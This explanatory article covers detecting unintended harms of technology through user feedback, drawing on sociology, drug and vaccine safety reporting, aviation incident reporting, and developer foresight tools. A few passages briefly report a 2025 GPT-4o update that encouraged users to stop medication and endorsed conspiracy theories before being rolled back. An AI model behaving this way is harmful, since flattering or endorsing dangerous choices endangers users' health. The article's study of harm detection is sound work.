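# Detecting the unintended harms of technology early through user feedback

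## Why the harms of a technology often come to light late

Detecting the unintended harms of a technology through user feedback means collecting people's accounts of using a product, or of having it used on them, and searching them for problems its makers missed. Drug regulators and aviation authorities have run systems for this for decades, but makers of artificial intelligence (AI) products have so far built little that compares. The practice exists because some harms appear only after a product is released. Makers can test it on only a limited number of people for a limited time, and many more people then use it, often in ways the makers did not expect. Long before AI, sociologists and technology policy researchers studied why such harms so often take years to come to light and why they are so hard to correct afterwards.

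### Unintended and unanticipated consequences

An unintended consequence of a technology is an effect that its makers did not aim for, though they may have foreseen it. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, gives the example of a painkiller that also causes drowsiness. The drowsiness is unintended, but the doctor expects it and warns the patient not to drive. An unanticipated consequence is an unintended effect that the makers also did not foresee. If the same painkiller turned out after five years to damage the liver, and nobody had suspected it, the damage would be unanticipated.

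When a maker foresees a harm, it can warn about it on the label, restrict who gets the product, or decide that the benefits outweigh it. When nobody has foreseen the harm, someone has to discover it before the maker can respond.

Researchers often blur the distinction between unintended and unanticipated consequences. Benbya, Strich and Trieu (2025), in *Accounting for Unintended Consequences in IS Research*, reviewed work on information systems and found that most of it labels outcomes "unintended" without considering whether anyone anticipated them. Many studies also leave out the question "unintended by whom". The history of cigarettes shows why that question matters. Tobacco companies set out to make an enjoyable product, learned from their own research that it caused cancer, and went on selling it for decades while funding campaigns of denial, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts.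 Cancer was never the aim, so it remained an unintended consequence, but the companies came to anticipate it while many smokers still had no idea of it. The companies would have learned little from ill smokers' reports, but regulators and other smokers could have learned a great deal.

### Merton's five causes

In his 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why deliberate action has results that nobody foresaw, and named five causes. The examples here are later than his essay.

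The most obvious reason is that people lack the knowledge to predict the harm. Companies were already using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of synthetic chemicals, on a large scale when Molina and Rowland discovered in the 1970s that chlorine from them destroys ozone in the stratosphere. Even a conscientious manufacturer twenty years earlier would not have known what to look for.

Errors of judgement often arise because people assume that what worked before will work again. Andrews cites a computerised system for entering doctors' orders that was meant to reduce medical mistakes. Patient deaths rose significantly after it was introduced, because it did not work in real conditions as its planners had expected.

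Another cause is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the direct result so much that they do not consider other effects. The Australian government's "Robodebt" programme, an automated system for recovering welfare debts, fits this description. It was meant to streamline collection, but it caused severe psychological distress among the people it targeted.

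Basic values can have a similar effect. When people follow a principle without considering the consequences, those consequences may undermine the principle. Benbya and her co-authors describe research on privacy rules within organisations. When the burden of the rules seemed to outweigh the benefits, staff ignored or misread them and worked around them, so measures meant to protect privacy weakened privacy compliance.

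Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes and so turn out wrong. A navigation app that shows a side street as clear may send enough drivers there to block it.

User feedback helps more with some of these causes than with others. It can supply missing knowledge and expose mistaken assumptions. But when the cause is immediate interest, feedback may change nothing, because the people who receive it have reasons not to act on it.

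### The Collingridge dilemma

Merton explained why people fail to foresee effects. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain, asked what happens when they discover those effects later. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that to avoid a harmful effect, people must know that the technology has or will have it, and they must be able to change the technology. Early in a technology's life, they lack that knowledge, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

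Collingridge illustrated this with the car, an example described in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996). In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems caused by lead in petrol. Those effects are now well known, but changing the car means changing many other things too.

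The dilemma therefore combines a problem of information with a problem of power. When a product launches, almost nothing is known about its effects. Knowledge grows as more people use the product, for longer and in more varied circumstances. Some of it cannot exist sooner because some effects depend on how people adjust to the product. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, mentions drivers who respond to a more efficient car by driving more, which can undo up to a third of the fuel saving. The product is easy to change at first, but becomes harder to change as other technologies come to depend on it, firms and workers acquire an interest in keeping it, and users build habits around it. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

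Detection is early if it comes while the product is still easy to change, which may mean within a week for one product and within ten years for another. Developers can improve the odds of early detection by learning about harms faster or by keeping the product easy to change for longer.

Withdrawn medicines give a rough idea of how long the delays can be. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied products withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. The median time from launch to the first report of an adverse reaction was 8 years, and the median time from that report to the first withdrawal was another 6. For drugs launched after 1960, the figures were 4 and 3 years. Drugs whose adverse reactions were reported sooner after launch were not withdrawn any faster once the report was made, which suggests that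 better information alone does not solve the problem of power. Entrenchment presumably does not explain the whole delay between report and withdrawal, since some of that time would have been spent checking whether the drug was to blame. The sample also includes only harms that somebody eventually found.

More recent figures look better, although they mostly cover actions milder than withdrawal. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, followed 52 cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved on early evidence between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of these actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons.

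Harms from software can be noticed and corrected much faster. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users began to complain online that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. About a week later, OpenAI had undone the update (Dai, Raji and colleagues, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, 2025). It could restore the previous version without recalling products or building a new factory.

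### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge doubted that anyone could improve early prediction enough to escape the dilemma, so he advised decision-makers to prefer choices that they can correct. He calls a decision highly "corrigible" when "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and when the mistake's costs are small and easy to remove. User feedback is part of this remedy because it can help people discover mistakes early.

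In Genus and Stirling's account, decision-makers who follow this advice should keep several technical options open, so that society does not depend on one. Where nobody knows what a correction would cost, they should choose options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. Many small units are better in this respect than a few very large ones. Collingridge studied nuclear power, high-rise housing built from prefabricated systems, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and found in them the features of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Such projects may be cheaper per unit while all goes well, but they are very expensive to correct.

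Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew that it would need monitoring. If early prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge held, the cost of staying flexible cannot be predicted either. Croy also argues that knowledge of a technology's effects is a matter of degree. The effects of an electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908. He concludes more modestly that some of the alternatives under development should be correctable. The point about cost counts against large investments in flexibility, such as building ten small plants instead of one big one. It seems weaker against a channel for complaints, which is usually cheap compared with the product and does not require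 anyone to name the harm in advance.

Other critics doubt that technologies always become harder to control as they spread. Parson argues that experience since 1980 refutes the strongest version of Collingridge's dilemma. Industrial countries began to clean up cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road, but they did eventually control the pollution. Fatal accidents in civil aviation have declined for decades. Parson argues that even nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case of his dilemma, has done far less harm than people feared, because engineers built in several layers of protection and almost nobody opposed strict safety rules. Parson also cautions that a few good decades may be too short a test of the risk of rare disasters.

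In Parson's survey, control has gone well where the way a product causes harm was already familiar, even if the product was new. Control has been slower and more contentious, and lateness has done the most damage, where scientists had to discover a new mechanism of harm, as with CFCs, or where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology. Smartphones, social media and many AI products are of the second kind, so their makers' existing knowledge is a poor guide to their harms and users' experience is more valuable.

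### From harm to correction

Collingridge's dilemma is about timing. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that the dilemma leaves out how knowledge that somebody already has fails to reach anyone who could use it. In one example, a data engineer adds a step that turns addresses into map locations, and this step carries the demographic make-up of each neighbourhood into a set of risk scores. The engineer knows about the step but regards it as routine, so nobody raises the question of fairness.

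Knowledge of a product's harms can fail to get from its users to its makers. After the product harms someone, several steps must happen before the makers learn of it, and each can fail.

| What has to happen next | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The person notices the harm | A rejected loan applicant does not know that she qualified |
| The person connects it to the product | A patient puts the side effect down to age |
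| The person reports it | A customer grumbles to a friend and switches brands |
| Someone combines the reports | Ten clinics hold one report each |
| Someone recognises a signal | The pattern sits unread among thousands of complaints |
| Someone acts | The maker doubts the evidence or balks at the cost |

A failure at any step before the last hides the harm from the people who could correct it, and a failure at the last step leaves the harm uncorrected. The losses at each step also multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product harms 1,000 people, half of them notice, half of those suspect the product, and one in ten of those reports it, for a total of 25 reports. A campaign that doubled the rate of reporting would yield 50 reports, but they would achieve nothing if each went to a different office.

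Here, a report means one person's account of a specific bad experience with a specific product. A general complaint that "AI gives bad advice" doesn't count, because nobody could trace it to a product and fix the problem.

The reference population is everyone exposed to the product, such as all the people who received a vaccine or applied to a bank for a loan. A count of reports means very little without it. Twenty-five reports of headaches from 500 users would be worrying, while 25 from 50 million might be coincidence, because people get headaches anyway. The people who send the reports cannot make this comparison themselves. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* that someone who has had a bad experience with a system may be unable to tell whether it was an isolated incident or part of a pattern until they can compare it with others'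 experiences.

A signal is a pattern in reports or other data that justifies an investigation but does not yet prove harm. The term comes from drug safety. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which screens the World Health Organization's global database of suspected side effects, treats a signal as a hypothesis that usually rests on more than one report. According to UMC's *What is a signal?*, a signal can also concern a known side effect, such as by suggesting that it is more severe than doctors thought or that one group of patients is at special risk. User feedback can thus correct what makers believe about the harms they anticipated, as well as uncover harms they did not. Once a, signal has been detected, the next step is to assess whether the medicine causes the effect. National regulators then decide whether to change the patient leaflet, issue a public warning or withdraw the drug.

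Reports of odd behaviour after the 2025 ChatGPT update reached OpenAI within days, although no formal system existed to collect them. The update affected users of every kind at once, so they could easily connect the behaviour to the product. They could show it in a single post, and OpenAI saw the public posts accumulate. Dai and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from this, because many serious faults affect only a small share of users and do not make a popular post.

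## Looking for harms before release

By the time users complain about a harm in public, it has already happened. Developers can look for harms earlier in two ways. They can try to imagine what might go wrong, which takes few resources and can begin before anyone writes code, but a team can list only the harms its members think of. They can also give the product to a small number of people and see what happens. Such a trial can expose harms that nobody imagined, if they are common enough and appear quickly enough to affect a participant.

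### Consequence scanning

Consequence scanning is a workshop in which a product team lists the possible effects of what it is building and decides what to do about them. Doteveryone, a British think tank, designed it for agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles. Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning* advises teams to hold a session when they conceive a product, when they plan its roadmap and when they create a feature. A session lasts 45 minutes to an hour, according to Murray Design Playbook's *Consequence Scanning*. Consequence scanning is voluntary, unlike the formal assessments that some governments require.

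The team identifies the product's intended and unintended consequences, then decides which positive ones to focus on and which ones to mitigate.

Suppose a team is building a chatbot to answer tenants' questions for a housing association. If it follows Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Recommended Structure*, the facilitator opens by explaining the focus of the session and posting the intended consequences: tenants get answers at night, and staff take fewer calls. Everyone then writes answers to the first question in silence, which makes it harder for senior people to steer the others. They post their notes and group similar ones. An engineer has written that the chatbot might quote an old rule about rent arrears. Someone from the call centre has written that tenants often mention damp or a broken lock while calling about something else, and that nobody will hear of these problems if the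 calls stop. In a second quiet period, people add ideas prompted by the notes on the wall.

Next, the team sorts the notes by whether it can act on, influence or only monitor each consequence. The facilitator then asks the second and third questions, and everyone votes at the same time by putting dots on the notes. In the closing discussion, the team works out what the consequences it can act on mean for the product, looks for improvements it can make quickly and assigns responsibilities. The engineer might agree to check the date of every rule the chatbot can quote, and a designer might add a question about repairs to the end of each chat.

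The team leaves with a log of its answers and of who will do what, and moves the tasks into its backlog. Whoever reads complaints after release can use the notes marked "monitor" as a list of things to look out for.

A team that runs short of ideas can use Doteveryone's prompt sheet, *Unintended Consequences of Digital Technology*. Its six headings are uneven distribution of benefits, unforeseen uses, erosion of trust, environmental impact, changes in norms and behaviour, and displacement and shifts in society. Prompts cannot replace knowledge of how people use a service, so the charity mySociety recommends in *What is consequence scanning?* that both the users of a service and the officers who run it take part. Engineers alone would probably have missed the damp. mySociety also warns that intended consequences are not always good. In the example, staff wanted fewer calls, but the drop in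 calls hides the repairs.

### What developers do in practice

Few developers seem to do anything so organised. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers at North American universities whose work had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public. All 20 thought it important to consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. No one had a set process or used any of the existing tools for it. The subject came up by chance in lab meetings, or when a grant application or conference required a statement about it.

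Eighteen of these researchers described unintended consequences of their own work that had emerged in testing or after deployment. One had released a demonstration of a prototype, expecting few people to try it. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights fixing the system and answering critics on Twitter.

Many blamed the pressure to publish quickly, which Do and colleagues compare to Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest". Some assumed that research meant to do good would do little harm, or that their work was too obscure for anyone to misuse. Several relied on their university's ethics board to catch problems. But these boards protect study participants, and US rules exclude wider effects on society from their review.

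In *Security and Privacy Software Creators' Perspectives on Unintended Consequences*, Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 people who make security and privacy software, including secure messengers, password managers and virtual private networks (VPNs). Most of their teams had no formal process for anticipating harms, even though they set out to protect users and a failure can put those users in danger. They waited for users to contact customer support, review the app or post a problem on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

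One participant worked on software that detects stalkerware, the spying apps that abusers install on a partner's phone. Complaints rose after the developers added a warning feature. In some cases the warnings may have alerted the abuser, and users deleted the software. The feedback reached the developers only after the feature had put people at risk. Ramulu and colleagues argue that makers who rely on complaints shift the burden of finding harms onto users, especially the most vulnerable, who bear most of it.

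A few teams did involve users earlier. One browser maker tried out new features on volunteers, and a privacy engineer at another was consulting centres that help victims of domestic abuse. The engineer said nobody there had the authority to stop a feature because of an ethical risk, so foreseeing a harm would not necessarily have prevented it.

Both studies are small and rely on what people said about themselves. Participants had more reason to exaggerate their care than to play it down, so their admissions are fairly credible. The studies are a poor guide to large companies, though, because only one of the 14 software makers worked for an organisation of more than 1,000 people.

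For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 461,181 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Model cards are documents in which developers describe an AI model and its limitations. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substantive content, mostly because the developer had left the template's default text in place. Only about 2% of all the cards therefore had a substantive section on risks.

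### Tools that prompt foresight

Prompting seems to widen people's thinking. When Ramulu's team asked about topics taken from nine published toolkits, such as accessibility and addiction, participants considered many consequences that had not occurred to them. But a general question helps only someone who knows enough to answer it. Pang and Reinecke (2023), in *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools*, quote a question from a card about what challenges a system will face in other countries, which a developer who has never worked abroad may not be able to answer. They propose giving developers examples of past harms instead.

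*BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) catalogues harmful effects of technology. The system uses the language model GPT-3.5 to find articles about these effects, mostly in technology magazines, and to summarise each effect on a card. Users can browse the cards by technology and by the area of life affected, such as health or politics. The researchers checked 50 summaries against the original articles and found that 42 were accurate.

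In the first of two studies, nine researchers who specialised in social media, voice assistants or virtual reality listed undesirable consequences of their own technology. They began from memory, then searched online, then used BLIP, adding only new items at each stage. The figures are averages per person.

| | Memory | Online search | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| New consequences listed | 6.11 | 3.88 | 7.00 |
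| Areas of life covered | 4.11 | 2.78 | 5.00 |
| Minutes spent | 7.52 | 8.23 | 10.52 |

The fixed order worked against BLIP in one respect, because participants had used up their obvious ideas before they opened it. But BLIP gave them a catalogue of consequences, from which they could copy any they had not yet listed. The result is good evidence that specialists know only some of the harms already on record in their own field. The study did not test whether reading about old harms helps them foresee a new one.

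In the second study, six doctoral students spent an average of 13 minutes looking for material relevant to their own projects and bookmarked between seven and eight items each. One was building a model that adapted to users' preferences, and had not thought this could do harm until an article described how voice assistants may reduce creativity by personalising too much. All six agreed that BLIP would be useful to others in their field. Four found it useful for their own project, and three said they would use it again. A robotics researcher felt unqualified to deal with the social and economic problems described on the cards.

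That reaction supports the suggestion in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025; "RAI" stands for "responsible AI") that such tools probably work best for developers who already want to use them.

Other tools use a language model to generate possible harms. AHA! (2023), an early example, generates short scenes in which an AI system's failure hurts different kinds of people. *AI LEGO* (Wu et al., 2025) uses language models to help team members who do not build AI think about whom a design might affect. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) describes a method closer to simulating users, in which a model writes stories about people whom a proposed medical system helps or harms, and participants discuss the stories with AI agents. In a user study, these discussions led participants to explore risks and benefits more creatively. The invented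 patients' experiences are still guesses, so they can suggest what to ask real patients but cannot replace their answers.

Researchers have mostly judged these tools by the ideas they produce or by what users think of them. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) surveyed 30 designers and interviewed 12 about a set of cards that pair values with harms, and the designers found the cards clear and valuable. For *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), eight raters, including two of the paper's authors, counted how many of the generated risks were correct.

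*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system that takes a description of a new AI product and ranks 2,034 past incidents by how relevant they are to it. The system compares the product with each incident on eight features, including the type of technology and the intended users, and also measures how similar the two descriptions are. For an email marketing tool, it picked a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler system that matched only the text picked a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge.

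The language model GPT-4o rated RiskLens's choice more relevant in 86.2% of 246 such comparisons, and in 85.3% of 150 comparisons for products from the twenty months after the training data ended. Nobody checked whether these later products caused a similar harm, so the second test also measured only apparent relevance, not whether RiskLens can forecast harms. Tang and colleagues had also used GPT-4o's relevance scores to train RiskLens, although one of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o's choices in 86% of a sample of 50 pairs. In a separate study, 21 people rated their risk assessment plans more highly after using RiskLens, but there was no control group, so the improvement could have come from spending longer on the plan.

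None of these evaluations compared a tool's predictions with the harms the products later caused. To do that, researchers would have to record the tool's list of predicted harms when a product launched, wait a year or two, and count how many of the harms that emerged were on it. They would also need to count false alarms, because a list of every conceivable harm would be useless even though it missed nothing.

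Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers listed on model cards with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports. Malicious uses such as fraud made up 4% of the listed risks but 22% of the recorded harms, while bias and toxic content made up 44% of the risks and 27% of the harms. This is only a rough check on developers' foresight, because the incidents did not necessarily involve the same models, many happened before developers wrote the cards, and journalists prefer to cover some kinds of harm. Even so, developers seem to think mainly about faults in the model and much less about what people will do with it. *RealHarm* (2025) raises a similar worry about the risk lists that safety researchers derive from theory and regulation, and offers 136 documented failures as a corrective.

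### Pilots, beta tests and staged release

Real users can reveal harms that a development team fails to imagine. In a pilot, the maker runs the product in one limited setting, such as a single hospital. In a beta test, volunteers try a nearly finished version and report the problems they find. In a staged release, the maker gives the product to a small share of customers, perhaps 1%, then to 5%, 25% and finally everyone. The maker pauses at each stage to examine complaints and usage records, and can stop or go back.

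All three expose the product to people with their own equipment, habits and purposes. They help only if the maker takes the results seriously. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o even though some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

How many people must take part? Suppose a product harms each user with probability p, independently of the others. One user escapes with probability 1 − p, so all n users in a trial escape with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the chance of seeing none must be no more than 5%:

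(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The condition therefore becomes −np ≤ −3, or

n ≥ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| The harm strikes | Users needed for a 95% chance of at least one case | Chance that a trial of 1,000 has at least one case |
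|---|---|---|
| 1 user in 100 | 300 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1% |

A trial of 1,000 people will probably miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000. If ten million people then adopt the product, it will harm about 1,000 of them. When a trial of n people produces no cases, the maker can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3/n. After a trial of 1,000 with no cases, the true rate could still be almost 3 in 1,000, or nearly 30,000 people harmed among ten million users.

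These figures assume that the maker learns of every case. In the invented example of 1,000 harmed people who sent 25 reports, only one in 40 reported the harm. At that rate, a maker would need 40 times as many users for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report, or 1.2 million users for a harm that affects one in 10,000. The product would have harmed about 120 of them. That number is the same however rare the harm is, because a rarer harm takes more users to detect but affects a smaller share of them. It falls only if a larger share of the harmed people report it. Pilots make this easier because the maker knows who the participants are and can ask all of them what went wrong.

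A single case of a common complaint, such as headaches, may not be enough to show that the product caused it, so the maker will also need to compare users with similar people who do not have the product.

Even a large trial can miss a harm if its participants are unlike later users. The rule assumes that both groups face the same risk, but volunteers for a beta test tend to be enthusiasts who are good with technology. If a fault affects only people who use a screen reader and none of them volunteers, even a trial with 100,000 participants will miss it.

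Trials are also short. A six-week test cannot reveal a harm that takes a year to develop, such as the loss of a skill that people have stopped practising.

Some harms appear only once a product is popular. A navigation app with 50,000 users might send enough drivers down a side street to block it, which would not happen with fifty testers. Fraudsters also have little reason to study a product that hardly anyone uses, so a trial is a poor way to discover the malicious uses that developers tend to overlook.

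The main advantage of staged release is that the maker can still withdraw the product easily while learning about its effects, which eases the Collingridge dilemma. This holds even if the first stage misses some harms. If a product has ten million customers, a first stage of 1% reaches 100,000 people. A harm that affects one in 10,000 would affect about ten of them, instead of 1,000 people in a full release, and the maker could withdraw the product before many people depended on it. If the maker chooses the 1% at random, it also avoids relying on volunteers and can compare the first group with the customers who are still waiting.

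The case for staged release is strongest for software that the maker can switch back overnight, and for harms that are mild and appear quickly. Slow harms may take longer to appear than any pause between stages, and effects of scale will emerge only in the last stages, when withdrawal is hardest. A maker also cannot recover leaked data or undo an injury. Staging reduces the number of people harmed, but the first group still bears the risk for everyone else. A stalkerware warning, for example, might provoke a violent partner. Even one such case in the first 1% of users is too many, and the developers would do better to consult domestic abuse centres before anyone installs it.

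## How users report harms and investigate them

After a full release, a maker can no longer question every user, as it could in a pilot, and mostly has to wait for someone to report a problem. Automated monitoring helps only partly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Yan and colleagues (2025) of failures in cloud services that run generative AI, which found that people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of them. Users can report bad experiences or look for harmful behaviour themselves. Medicine and aviation have the longest experience with reports, and their systems show that how well reporting works depends heavily on who may report, how sure they have to be, and what happens to them afterwards.

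### Medicines and vaccines

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1956 as a sedative and reached the UK in 1958. Its manufacturer promoted it heavily for morning sickness. Reports of babies with malformed limbs began in Germany in 1959, but the manufacturer denied any link, and the drug stayed on sale in both countries until late 1961. It harmed an estimated 10,000 babies worldwide, more than 500 of them in the UK. A committee under Jeremy Metters recounts in *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004) that Britain then had no formal system for monitoring the safety of medicines.

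In May 1964 Sir Derrick Dunlop, chair of the new Committee on Safety of Drugs, wrote to every doctor in the UK. He asked them to report without delay "any untoward condition in a patient which might be the result of drug treatment". Doctors were to use reply-paid yellow cards, which gave the Yellow Card Scheme its name.

The word "might" was important in that request because a doctor who has seen one strange case cannot prove what caused it. If doctors had to establish the cause first, each would wait for more cases, and a pattern spread across fifty practices would stay hidden. Dunlop also promised confidentiality, and health ministers undertook never to use the cards to discipline doctors or to question the cost of their prescriptions. These assurances mattered because doctors who report a bad reaction are often reporting on a drug they chose.

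Because the scheme accepts suspicions, some reports are mistaken. Nobody knows how many genuine reactions go unreported, or exactly how many patients took each medicine, so the reports cannot show how often a reaction occurs. They can still point to harms that trials missed. A new medicine may reach the market after trials on as few as 1,500 people. By the rule of three, a trial of that size can be relied on to include at least one case of a harm only if the harm affects at least one person in 500. In its first forty years, the scheme received nearly 500,000 reports from doctors, other health professionals and drug companies. These helped to reveal seizures in people taking bupropion, a drug for giving up smoking, and liver damage from the herbal remedy kava-kava.

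Reports increased in 1986 after the scheme put yellow cards inside doctors' prescription pads. Since 1976, new drugs have been marked with an inverted black triangle. The regulator asks doctors to report every suspected reaction to these drugs but only serious ones to older drugs, so doctors spend most of their reporting effort on the drugs about which least is known.

Patients had to wait much longer before they could file reports themselves. In the 1980s a working party advised against accepting reports from patients. According to the website Testing Treatments, the Metters committee favored accepting them because patients may notice effects that nobody else would report, and patients and carers have been able to file Yellow Cards since 2005.

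The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) was open to the public much earlier. It grew out of a 1986 law and has received over 2 million reports since 1990, most of them about mild effects such as fever, according to FDA's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Questions and Answers*. The FDA runs it with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anyone can file a report, and the law requires healthcare providers and vaccine manufacturers to report certain events. Staff seek more information about serious cases, such as deaths and hospital admissions, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*. When reports suggest that a vaccine may cause a harmful effect, scientists look for the same effect in other data before concluding that it does.

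They need that second step because many events follow a vaccination by coincidence. American babies receive most of their vaccines between two and six months of age, which is also when the risk of seizures and sudden infant death is highest. Even so, VAERS guidance encourages providers to report every adverse event, whether or not they think the vaccine caused it. If providers left out cases that seemed unrelated, they would be relying on existing medical knowledge, and the harms they would be most likely to miss are those nobody had anticipated.

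VAERS also publishes its reports, with patients' names removed, so outside researchers can check the agencies' work. But raw counts are easy to misread. In May 2025, for example, the agencies added follow-up reports on cases already in the public files, which increased the number of records even though nobody had reported a new event.

The US and British approaches have recently diverged on whether to pay doctors to report. The British Metters committee opposed payment because it regarded reporting as a professional duty. It also rejected making reporting compulsory, which had not raised reporting rates in other countries. In October 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced a plan that includes an updated monitoring system and reimbursement for doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research,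 reporting*). The physician Jake Scott has argued, in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, that the plan will make the evidence worse. Payment could persuade busy doctors to report more of what they see, but the resulting rise in reports can look just like one caused by a dangerous vaccine, so analysts would have to treat figures from before and after the change separately.

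### Aviation

Pilots have a stronger reason than doctors to keep quiet, because the incident they could report may be their own mistake. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System exists largely to overcome this reluctance. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the system was created after an investigation of a 1974 airline crash found that parts of the aviation system had not shared information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched the programme in April 1975. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their certificates, so within four months it had arranged for the space agency NASA, which has no such powers, to collect the reports.

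FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles a report. Suppose a pilot drifts into the wrong airspace and nobody else notices. She fills in a form with a strip that carries her name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA must pass it on with names attached. If not, an analyst can contact her with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it without keeping a copy, and deletes anything in the report that could identify her or others involved. The FAA may not use the report to punish her.

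If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she can prove, with the stamped strip, that she sent the report within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and must be the first that the FAA has found against her in five years.

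Confessing therefore benefits careless pilots but not reckless ones. The deadline also gets pilots to report while their memories are fresh. However, NASA cannot ask a pilot more questions once it has returned her strip. AOPA notes that pilots often file to obtain the waiver, so the reports probably over-represent incidents in which someone may have broken a rule.

Immunity from punishment would encourage reports about some AI products more than others. A nurse who relied on a faulty AI recommendation could, like a pilot who made an error, be punished for reporting it. A customer who got bad advice from a chatbot has little to fear from a regulator, but may not want a stranger to read the conversation.

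### Which harms to ask about

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, compared 11 US reporting systems and reviewed 21 studies to recommend a reporting system for AI. They propose requiring developers to report a short list of severe events and letting users and other businesses report lesser harms voluntarily. They argue that a broad reporting requirement would overwhelm the agency with trivial reports and obscure the dangerous events.

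A short list of harms can't include those that nobody anticipated. Dunlop's request worked for unanticipated reactions because it didn't name specific ones. Gailmard and her co-authors accept that their approach could direct scarce resources to speculative harms at first. The voluntary half of their proposal makes up for much of this if the form lets people describe a problem in their own words instead of choosing from a menu.

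### Reports, aggregation and action

Reports need to be analyzed and acted on as well as collected. Dai and colleagues use the term "aggregated individual reporting" for systems in which people affected by one particular product report specific experiences with it, the administrator combines those reports over time to find out how the product behaves, and certain results lead the administrator to act.

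One example is a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. A rejected applicant tells a non-profit organisation that she suspects discrimination, and gives her ethnicity and other details. Her report alone proves little, so the organisation combines it with others and compares the demographics of the people reporting with those of all applicants. If it finds that financially healthy Black applicants are rejected unusually often, it starts gathering evidence for a legal case. It helps to decide in advance what pattern would be enough, because an organisation that decides afterwards can always find a reason to wait.

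Many systems lack one of these parts. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accepts complaints about banks and other lenders and forwards each one to the company, which has to respond. A customer may get an answer or a refund, but the process handles complaints one at a time. Academic researchers have since found troubling patterns by aggregating the same complaints.

Much also depends on who runs the process, because the maker, a client organisation and an outsider differ in what they know and what they can do about it.

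| Administrator | What it can see | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT | Usage records and the date of every update | The product itself | It may ignore or conceal bad results |
| A client organisation, such as a hospital | How its own staff use the product and what goes wrong | Its own rules for using the product, and whether to keep it | It sees only its own users |
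| An outsider, such as a charity or regulator | Reports from users of many organisations, but often little else | Nothing directly, though it can use publicity or the law | It may lack data, money or authority |

Outside organizations differ in what they can do with reports. A drug regulator can demand data from a manufacturer and restrict a medicine, whereas a charity may only be able to publicize the reports it receives. Charities' projects also tend to rely on grants, and Dai et al. point out that many close. For a widely used product, it may be best for one organization to collect reports and another to fix the problems. NASA can win pilots' trust because it cannot punish them, and the FAA can then correct the problems that NASA finds. Similarly, an AI company could keep control of its product while an independent body received the reports and published the patterns in them.

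### What a useful report contains

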